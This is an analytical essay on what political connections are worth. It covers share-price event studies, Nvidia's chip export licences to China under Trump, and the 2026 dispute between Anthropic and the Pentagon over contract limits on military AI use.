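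### How to price a connection

Economists have tried to measure what access to officials is worth by using share prices. In an event study, they calculate how a company's shares would normally have moved on a given day and compare this with what happened. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The researcher estimates a and b from earlier months. Suppose a is zero and a company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market falls 1% one day, the shares would be expected to fall 1.2%, so if they rise 2% instead, the abnormal return is 3.2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

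News about a politician usually changes only the probability that a connection will be useful. If a friend in office would add 10% to a company's value, and the friend's chance of getting the job rises from 45% to 100%, the company's shares should rise by about 5.5%. Appointments are useful for studying leader effects because, as with the sudden deaths of executives, the change in share price reflects how much investors think this person differs from the likely alternatives.

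### Suharto's health

In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Fisman studied Indonesia under President Suharto, who ruled for more than three decades. Between 1995 and 1997, rumours about Suharto's health hit the Jakarta stock exchange six times. Fisman compared 79 companies in Indonesia's largest business groups, which consultants in Jakarta had scored from 1 to 5 for how much their profits depended on political connections. Companies owned by Suharto's children scored 5.

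The more dependent companies did worse in all six episodes. Each extra point on the dependence scale went with a further loss of 0.24 to 0.95 percentage points, and the gap was wider when the rumour was more alarming. Connected companies did not lose more than others on days of unrelated bad news, such as when Indonesia let its currency float in 1997, so they were not simply riskier.

To estimate the full value of the connections, Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would fall if Suharto suddenly died. The most common answer was 20%. In the pooled data, each additional point on the scale lowered a company's share price by 0.19%, plus 0.28% for every 1% that the market fell. With a 20% market fall, each point would therefore lower the share price by 0.19 + 0.28 × 20, or about 5.8%, and the four points between the bottom and top of the scale would lower it by about 23%.

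The 23% is the gap between the most and least dependent companies, though later authors often quote it as the share of a company's value that came from Suharto. It also relies on the bankers' guess about an event far more serious than any of the six rumours. Suharto's fall in 1998 could not test the estimate, because riots, a currency collapse and an international rescue happened at around the same time, and his successor was an ally. The six episodes are good evidence that connections were valuable, but the 23% is a rough extrapolation from them.

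### A Treasury secretary and a vice-president

In *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2013) found that connections had a large effect in the United States in 2008, even though the country has stronger courts and more independent agencies than Suharto's Indonesia had. On 21 November, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. Acemoglu and colleagues identified Geithner's connections from his office diary, the boards he served on, and which companies had their headquarters in New York.

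Stocks of financial companies connected to Geithner gained about 6% relative to similar ones by the end of the first full trading day, and about 12% after ten days. They fell behind in January 2009, when the Senate disclosed that he had failed to pay some taxes, and recovered when his confirmation began to look safe. The January results are less precise, but the reversal is hard to explain if these companies had only been recovering from the crisis.

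A week before the leak, the prediction market Intrade gave Geithner a 45% chance of the job. If investors still believed roughly that, the news raised his chances by up to 55 percentage points, and a 6% gain implies that having him in office was worth about 11% of a connected company's value. The ten-day gain would imply about 22%, but a lot else happened in that time.

The small number of connected companies is a weakness. The government rescued Citigroup, which had more ties to Geithner than any other company, during the weekend after the leak. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore removed the companies whose shares moved most closely with Citigroup's. Only 12 of the remaining companies had meetings in Geithner's diary, and some results depended on whether the investment company Blackstone was among them. However, connected companies had not gained from earlier rescues, which makes it less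 likely that investors were simply reacting to good news for big banks.

Acemoglu and colleagues think investors expected Geithner to rely on people he already knew when he had to decide quickly and with little oversight. They reject corruption as an explanation. Geithner did hire several people from Wall Street, and banks negotiated with the government over the results of its stress tests. But when the Treasury helped Citigroup again in February 2009, Citigroup's shares fell, so investors had apparently hoped for more than they got.

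Fisman, Fisman and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney*, found the opposite. They measured how the share prices of companies with board ties to Dick Cheney responded to his heart attacks, his unexpected selection as George W. Bush's running mate, and changes in Bush's chances in the 2000 election and in the likelihood of war in Iraq. In every case, they precisely estimated the value of the connection at zero. They concluded that American institutions prevent officials from doing favours for their friends.

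The powers of the two offices explain the results better than the strength of American institutions, which was much the same in both cases. A vice-president has influence but little formal authority over companies. In late 2008 the Treasury secretary controlled a $700 billion rescue fund and could decide which banks received money. This fits the expectation that individuals matter more when they have discretion and events move fast, although two cases are too few to establish it.

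Other American evidence also shows that connections can be valuable where institutions are strong. University of Warwick's *Economists calculate true value of who you know* summarises a study of lobbyists who had previously worked for members of Congress. Their revenue fell by 24% when their old employer left office, even though they knew as much about politics as before, so clients had been paying for the relationship. Companies can also lose value when a friend wins higher office. Do, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared narrow winners and losers of elections to Congress and found that a win reduced the value of companies run by the politician's former classmates by 3.2% after a week. They attribute this to closer scrutiny in higher office, which makes favours harder to give.

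### Visits to the White House

Meetings are probably the most relevant kind of access for AI companies. *All the President's Friends* (Brown and Huang) used White House visitor logs to identify 2,401 meetings between executives of large and medium-sized American companies and senior officials from 2009 to 2015. In the 12 trading days around a meeting, a company's shares gained an average of 0.38% more than expected. The gain was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27% for the rest.

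These effects are small, though 0.38% of a company worth $1 trillion would be $3.8 billion. The main difficulty is that executives don't visit at random. A company may get a meeting because it is already about to win a contract, in which case its shares would have risen anyway. Brown and Huang answer this with two other findings. Shares also rose when the government released the logs, especially if the press had not reported the visit. When Trump unexpectedly won in 2016, shares of companies with access to Obama's White House did about 0.70% worse over three days than those of similar companies without it.

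They also found that companies received more government contracts after the meetings than comparable companies did, and they found some evidence of more favourable regulation. This is evidence of actual benefits, not only of investors' hopes, but a meeting may still have been a sign that a contract was already on its way rather than the cause of it. Nobody can repeat the study for Trump's first term, because his administration stopped publishing the logs in 2017.

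### Ties to Trump

Trump's first victory allowed a cleaner test of personal ties. Few investors expected him to win, and because he had spent his career in business, most people who knew him had not met him to gain political influence. Schabus's *Presidential Power and Shareholder Wealth* finds that companies with network ties to Trump from before his campaign had higher abnormal returns around the election, and lost value if they later became disconnected from his administration. Michigan State University reports that the gains were as high as 3.7%, and that the companies' sales and operating income were up to 9% higher during his presidency. This study comes closer than the others on Trump to measuring the effect of a relationship, but his acquaintances may also have worked in industries that his policies helped.

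Studies of Trump's second victory mostly measure party loyalty. Koch and Schiereck's *How CEO donations drive stock prices* examined about 3,000 US companies after the 2024 election. Five days after the vote, the stocks of companies whose chief executives had leaned Republican in their donations had outperformed those of companies with Democratic-leaning chief executives by 3.5 percentage points.

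Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Political Capital*, followed the share prices of 71 companies through the 2024 presidential campaign. When Trump's chance of winning rose by one percentage point on the prediction market Polymarket, companies that gave mainly to Republicans gained 0.25% relative to those that gave mainly to Democrats. After a gunman wounded Trump in July 2024, his chances rose by 7.5 points, and the Republican group gained 1.2% on the next trading day. This is the study's most convincing evidence, because the attack had nothing to do with any company's business.

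The two studies' estimates do not fit together well. Trump's probability on Polymarket rose by about 33 points on election day. At 0.25% a point, the gap between the two groups should have been about 8%, more than twice what Koch and Schiereck found. Differences in samples and periods may explain some of the discrepancy, but it is still a reason not to extrapolate from 0.25% a point to the full value of political alignment.

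A donation to a party is also a poor measure of a relationship with its leader. Oil companies give mostly to Republicans and benefit from Republican energy policy, so their shares would probably have risen if any Republican had won. To isolate Trump's effect, a study would have to compare his victory with another Republican's.

It can be hard to tell favour from policy, as a change in who opens investigations shows. On 10 March 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, withdrew its enforcement director's power to open formal investigations. Staff then needed approval from the commissioners, two Republican appointees and one Democrat. *The Market Value of Political Alignment* (Hafeez, Tosun and Eshraghi, 2026) studied 766 companies and found that over the next three days those with Republican-leaning chief executives gained 0.8 percentage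 points more than those with Democratic-leaning ones. It concluded that investors were rewarding alignment with the administration.

Another of their results suggests a different explanation. When the SEC gave its staff the power to open investigations in 2009, under Obama, Republican-leaning companies lost value. They should have gained if investors cared mainly about political favour, because the decisions moved away from a commission whose chair Obama had appointed. Both that loss and the gains in 2025, when the SEC took the power back, make sense if these companies benefit when investigations are harder to open, whoever is in charge. The 2025 gains were also larger for companies with a higher predicted risk of misconduct. However, technology shares fell steeply on the same day, 10 March, and comparing companies within the same industry may not remove all of that effect.

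### The quarrel between Trump and Musk

Investors seemed to put a value on Elon Musk's closeness to Trump. Tesla, where Musk is chief executive, gained more than $450 billion in market value in the weeks after the 2024 election, as investors expected him to benefit from the relationship. When the two men fell out in public on 5 June 2025, Tesla lost about $150 billion in one day, according to Fortune (2025).

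The loss did not last. London Loves Business reports that by 16 September the shares had risen 48% from their low after the quarrel, helped by progress on driverless taxis and Musk's share purchases. Seth Goldstein, an analyst quoted by Good Morning America, had warned in June against overstating Trump's role in Tesla's fortunes. The quarrel may have done some lasting damage that other news outweighed, but the $150 billion loss measures investors' alarm on one day rather than Trump's effect on the company.

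The friendship also had costs. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* compares sales in Democratic and Republican counties and estimates that Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 without Musk's partisan activities. Much of that period came before Musk joined the government, so the estimate covers his politics in general. Still, a company that sells to the public can lose customers over a tie that helps it with officials. Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Political Ties* that companies deal with this risk by suspending political donations when an issue attracts attention and resuming them afterwards. Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) conclude in *Politics and Finance*, a review of the field, that political ties generally go with higher shareholder value but can be costly in times of political disruption.

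### From expectations to decisions

Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Even when they correctly expect a company to do well, the reason may be a policy that helps its whole industry. To find out whether officials favour particular companies, researchers need to look at the officials' decisions.

Tariff exemptions provide such a record. When Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, companies could apply to have individual products exempted, and the US Trade Representative decided each case. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee and colleagues, covers more than 7,000 applications from public companies, of which officials approved 14.6%. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), donations of $35,000 to Republican candidates raised a company's chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points, while donations to Democrats lowered it.

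Judging by share prices, an exemption was worth about $51 million to the median company in the study, according to Lehigh University. Raising the chance of getting one by 3.9 percentage points would therefore be worth about $2 million, nearly 60 times the donation. This does not prove that a company could have bought approval, because donors may have differed from other applicants in ways the study could not measure. Better lawyers or closer contact with officials might explain why Republican donors succeeded more often, but not why Democratic donors, who could also afford good lawyers, did worse than companies that gave nothing.

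This is stronger evidence of favouritism than any of the share-price studies, but it concerm party donations, not friendship with the president. Trump probably never saw most of the applications. The evidence also comes from a process that lacked effective oversight by Congress or regulators, as the researchers wrote for ProMarket. Licensing of AI chips shares some of these features, since officials decide case by case and have wide discretion. However, there are far fewer applicants, and each decision is important enough to reach the president. This leaves more room for a personal relationship to matter and makes its influence harder to study statistically.

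Anthropic and OpenAI had no public share price for most of the period from 2023 to 2026, so researchers can learn little from event studies about what the companies' relationships with officials were worth. Nvidia is publicly traded, but its share price responds to so much other news that only a very large effect from a meeting with officials would stand out. The US government also keeps export licence applications confidential, so researchers cannot compare successful and unsuccessful applicants as they did with tariffs. For chips, they have to rely mainly on the four case tests.

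## Did Nvidia's access to Trump decide the rules on chip sales to China?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became one of Donald Trump's closest allies in business, and several decisions on selling AI chips to China came within days of a meeting between them. The evidence is better than usual because a congressional committee has published some of the normally confidential licence figures for these chips.

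### The H20

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted AI chip exports to China, mainly by limiting how much computing power an exported chip may have. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay under the limit. It has far less computing power than the company's best chips but keeps fast memory, so it is poor at training AI models and good at running them. Chinese companies bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, partly because they expected Washington to ban the chip.

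By early April, officials had a curb on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China ready. On 4 April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. Five days later, Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the White House had put the curb on hold. One of their sources said this came after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. Feng and Allyn also cite a staff shortage at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that handles export controls, as a cause of delay.

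The reprieve was short. Nvidia later said to investors that the government had told it on 9 April, the day the report appeared, that the H20 would need a licence. On 14 April Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States, and the same day officials told it that the requirement would last indefinitely. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. Its smaller American rival AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308 chip.

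Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia said the government had promised it licences, and AMD made a similar announcement within a day. In August both companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump said he asked Huang for 20% and Huang bargained him down.

Two officials defended the reversal in public. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that keeping Nvidia out would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the income to compete elsewhere. Huang had been making a similar case since at least April, when he warned that China was "right behind us" and singled out Huawei (King and Hordern, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*, 2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the sales were part of a deal to obtain Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said that China would get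 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Lutnick had taken a different position at his confirmation hearing in January, when he told senators that China must stop using American tools to compete with America.

### Blackwell and the H200

Huang then lobbied in October 2025 to sell China a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, advised Trump against it. Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of the month and did not offer him the chip.

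The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, but it does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. Huang visited Trump again on 3 December. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and that the Commerce Department was working out similar terms for AMD and Intel (Boak, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*, 2025).

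The government was to receive 25% this time. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing H200 applications one by one, subject to security conditions, and Trump imposed a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States for the tariff to apply. The government probably chose this arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

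### Licences, sales and new rules in 2026

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). It adds that some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The approvals took six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

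Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s, but required them to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

On November 12 Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she did. On the 15th BIS released a new rule on chips outside China. On the 17th Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China. On the 23rd the board reinstated Huang at Trump's urging, days after refusing to take him back.

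The new rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres anywhere now need a licence if they use advanced American chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and exporters need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS still considers H200 sales to China case by case.

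Congress is close to setting a limit of its own. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 policy in place, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

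### The case for structure

In April 2025 China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short within weeks. The US government needed something to offer, and the H20 was a small concession because Chinese companies had been buying it legally until April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, like Lutnick, described the H20 as part of the bargaining. On this view, the government already had its own reason to give way by the time of Huang's July meeting.

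The United States also relaxed a rule that had nothing to do with Huang. In September 2025 BIS extended its export controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. It suspended the rule that November as part of the trade truce with China, and has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the truce ends (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). The government was evidently willing to ease export controls in return for calmer relations with China, even when no chief executive was seeking a particular sale.

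Nvidia's size gave it influence too. It was worth $4.5 trillion in December 2025, and a sharp fall in its shares would have hurt millions of American savers. But its value had grown roughly tenfold between October 2022 and January 2025, while the Biden administration was tightening the controls. Nvidia's importance better explains why a president would listen to its chief executive than why he would let it sell to China.

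China's progress in chipmaking strengthens the case for structural forces, because a ban does less good if Huawei can soon supply similar products. In 2025, Chinese chips were only a partial substitute. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Feng and Allyn that the H20 was better than many Chinese chips and that China could not make enough of its own.

People often include Trump's habit of exchanging restrictions for money among the structural explanations. In August 2025, for example, the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, two weeks after Trump had demanded that its chief executive resign, so Intel did not need his friendship to reach a deal. But by the definitions used here, the habit is a leader effect rather than a structural force, because most other presidents would not have shared it. Trump would have had this habit whoever ran Nvidia.

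### The case for Huang

Trump's approval of H200 sales to China is the best evidence that Huang mattered. It came more than five weeks after the truce with Xi, which had not required it. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, so the approval can't have been a concession that China badly wanted. Three senior officials had just opposed selling Blackwell chips, and many in Congress wanted tighter controls, but Huang wanted the sale and Trump was willing to listen to him.

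Trump's opinion of Nvidia also seems to have changed as he got to know Huang. He said in July 2025 that he had once thought of breaking up the company, before he knew much about it or its chief executive. By September 2026, friction between the two men had given way to alignment, according to *The Trump-Jensen speakerphone diplomacy* (Chen, 2026).

Trump stood by Huang when it was politically risky. Intelligence officials briefed Trump twice about the businesswoman. He did nothing after the first briefing and took Huang to Beijing after the second, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Barber's *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings* (2026). Nvidia had pledged $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Two days before Huang resigned, Trump phoned him and urged him to fight for his job (Political Wire, *Trump Had Urged Nvidia’s Jensen Huang to Fight*, 2026).

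Huang's reinstatement was an even clearer favour. Trump said afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). CBS News found in *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* that administration officials had spent the weekend planning Huang's return and had given Nvidia assurances about it. The officials attributed the effort to economic concerns, which may be true, but Nvidia already had an interim chief executive. Trump has a motive to exaggerate his influence over the board, but the board had rejected Huang only days earlier, and its announcement acknowledged input from senior officials.

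### Applying the four tests

Huang's access probably made the H200 approval more likely and may have brought the H20 licences forward. Trump's own beliefs about trade and China seem to have mattered more than his liking for Huang.

The timing looks impressive until the failures are included.

| Contact between Huang and Trump | What followed |
|---|---|
| 4 April 2025, dinner at Mar-a-Lago | Officials delayed the H20 curb, then imposed it within days |
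| 10 July 2025, White House | Nvidia announced on 14 July that it would get H20 licences |
| 6 August 2025, White House | The Commerce Department began issuing the licences two days later |
| October 2025, lobbying for Blackwell | Trump did not approve it |
| 3 December 2025, White House | Trump approved the H200 on 8 December |

The two men also spoke often. If they talked every two weeks, about a third of unrelated decisions would fall within five days after a conversation. Lutnick had said in November 2025 that the H200 question was already on Trump's desk, so the December meeting did not start the process, although it could have settled the question.

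AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has no comparable public friendship with Trump. Yet AMD faced the same restriction in April 2025, won the same reprieve in July and agreed to the same 15% revenue share in August. The January 2026 rule also covered one of AMD's more powerful chips. If Trump had been rewarding a friend, he could have given Nvidia better terms than its rival.

But AMD's success does not show that Huang was unnecessary, because export rules usually set technical thresholds that apply to every company, so AMD would have benefited from anything Huang obtained. AMD also lobbied for itself. In September 2026 both companies were asking the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Comparing how often and how quickly BIS approved each company's applications would be a better test of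 favouritism, but the committee's totals combine the two companies.

Trump was on good terms with Huang both in October 2025, when he held Blackwell back, and in December, when he approved the H200, so their friendship can't explain why he treated the two chips differently. The H200 was an older chip, which made it easier to defend to advisers who worried about China's army.

A different Nvidia chief executive, one Trump barely knew, would have had the same commercial interest and could have made the same arguments about Huawei, probably with Sacks's support. That person might have had to wait longer to see the president and found it harder to overcome resistance from Rubio and others.

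Something like this substitution happened for 11 days in November 2026, and policy tightened. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's view that the new rule showed that the Huang affair was influencing the administration. But the Journal also called the rule "long-awaited", and officials can hardly have written it in the three days after Huang resigned. The scandal may have sped up its release or made some of its terms stricter.

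This episode is much weaker evidence than the deaths in office that economists have studied, because the event that removed Huang also drew attention to chip smuggling and Chinese espionage. The change may also have involved people other than Huang. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Agencies rarely disown authorship of their own regulations, so the announcement suggests that Lutnick's department had lost some control of chip policy.

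Replacing Trump would probably have made a bigger difference. Kamala Harris might have allowed H20 sales in order to end the magnet shortage, but an administration that continued Biden's policy would have been unlikely to approve the H200. A Republican who thought like Rubio might have refused both.

As a rough guess, with Trump as president and Huang running Nvidia, the chance that Washington would allow H20 sales to China by the end of 2025 might have been 75%. It might have been 65% if someone Trump didn't know had run Nvidia, and 45% with Huang there but another plausible president. For the H200, the three figures might be 50%, 30% and 15%. On these guesses, Huang's relationship with Trump would have added 10 points for the H20 and 20 for the H200, and having Trump as president would have added 30 and 35. Other people could reasonably choose different numbers, but they would have to choose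 quite strange ones for the relationship to matter more than the president.

The H200 policy outlasted Huang's resignation, and his return has not undone the November rule. The 15% revenue share was less durable. The government never published it as a regulation, and the tariff took its place when the H200 replaced the H20 as the main chip on offer.

Congress had put the AI Overwatch Act into the defence bill in July 2026, well before the scandal. The resignation added momentum, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that lawmakers increasingly agreed on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). If the defence bill passes in its present form, the president will lose his discretion over Blackwell until at least mid-2028, and Huang will need to persuade Congress as well as Trump.

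### China's refusal to buy

Nvidia needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to sell a chip in China, and Huang had a friend only in the US government. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. In 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Although Nvidia had US licences, it sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that October.

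Within days of the H200 decision, Sacks acknowledged that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to become independent in semiconductors. This undermines his earlier argument, because offering American chips cannot do much to keep China dependent if Beijing will limit them to protect Huawei.

H200 sales reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At that rate, annual sales would be just under $10 billion, whereas Huang predicted in 2025 that the Chinese market would soon be worth about $50 billion. Kress did not explain the halt, which came five days after she took over from Huang. Beijing's import limits are a likelier cause than the handover, since around 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. That figure may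 be too high, because even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times Nvidia's H200 sales that quarter.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about addiction may also have hurt sales. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that some Chinese leaders found it insulting, and that officials then looked for ways to discourage purchases of the H20. Beijing had wanted to replace foreign chips for years, so the insult probably affected the timing more than the policy.

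## Did personal hostility decide the dispute between Anthropic and the US government?

Unlike Jensen Huang, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made enemies in the Trump administration. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon's negotiator called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". Several people involved blamed the quarrel on personalities, but the two sides also disagreed about whether a company that sells AI to the military may limit how the military uses it.

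### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review, while those terms were in force.

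That autumn the Pentagon wanted to use Claude more widely and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. They had 180 days, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon was pressing OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI for the same terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

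The Pentagon had practical reasons for this. A senior official told Axios that the two exclusions left a lot of grey area, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk having Claude block one unexpectedly. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes another official as saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Officials also argued that elected leaders should decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a company's terms of service should not add further limits.

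The Pentagon's dependence on one supplier made this more urgent, and would have worried most defence secretaries. Claude was the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the official quoted by Axios admitted that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders' alarm when they realised how indispensable Anthropic had become.

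Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision, because a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also thought that AI let governments use information about Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate, so allowing "all lawful uses" would permit surveillance that legislators had never considered. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

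Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth roughly 1% of its annual revenue, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). In the bargaining model described earlier, hostility can more easily prevent a deal when the gain from it is small.

### How the talks collapsed

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, negotiated with Amodei from early December. He asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei outraged Michael by saying officials should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said every draft it proposed had allowed missile defence. Both sides may be partly right, since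 Michael could have heard an offer to make exceptions by telephone as a demand for a veto.

The next argument followed the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military had used Claude through the software company Palantir. When someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's role, a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

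When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

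Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*, this infuriated defence officials, who thought he was trying to impress his own staff and engineers at rival companies. They felt that if he wanted to walk away, he should have done it quietly.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. A person familiar with the talks said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves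 across Silicon Valley* that Michael was still on the phone with the company when Hegseth's post appeared.

On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation, which no American company had received before. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day later he announced on X that there was no active negotiation, Axios reported in *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived*.

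On 4 March, the news site The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal as "safety theater", accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying, and said officials disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. Amodei later apologised for the memo. The memo cannot explain the designation, because Hegseth had signed that before the memo was published, and there is no evidence that officials had seen it by then. But its publication may help explain why an agreement that seemed close on the morning of 4 March had fallen through by the 5th.

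### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Hegseth's post and said it had kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, hostility would be the obvious explanation. The terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) are similar to what Anthropic wanted, but with real differences.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
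|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exclusions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law might allow it | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, with an exception for missile defence | The AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
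| Technical control | Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off the models it has supplied | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, and its staff help oversee them |

The clearest difference is in the weapons clause. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply regardless of Pentagon policy, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only where the law or the Pentagon's rules require human control. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the Pentagon could not loosen the contract by changing them. The published wording supports this most clearly for one weapons directive, which it cites by date.

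OpenAI also relied on keeping its models in the cloud, reasoning that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had considered a similar arrangement and rejected it because a drone in a combat zone can connect to a distant data centre, so a model in Virginia could still make the decision to kill. Anthropic's objection seems technically sound, though OpenAI would be more likely to notice such a use because it runs the system itself.

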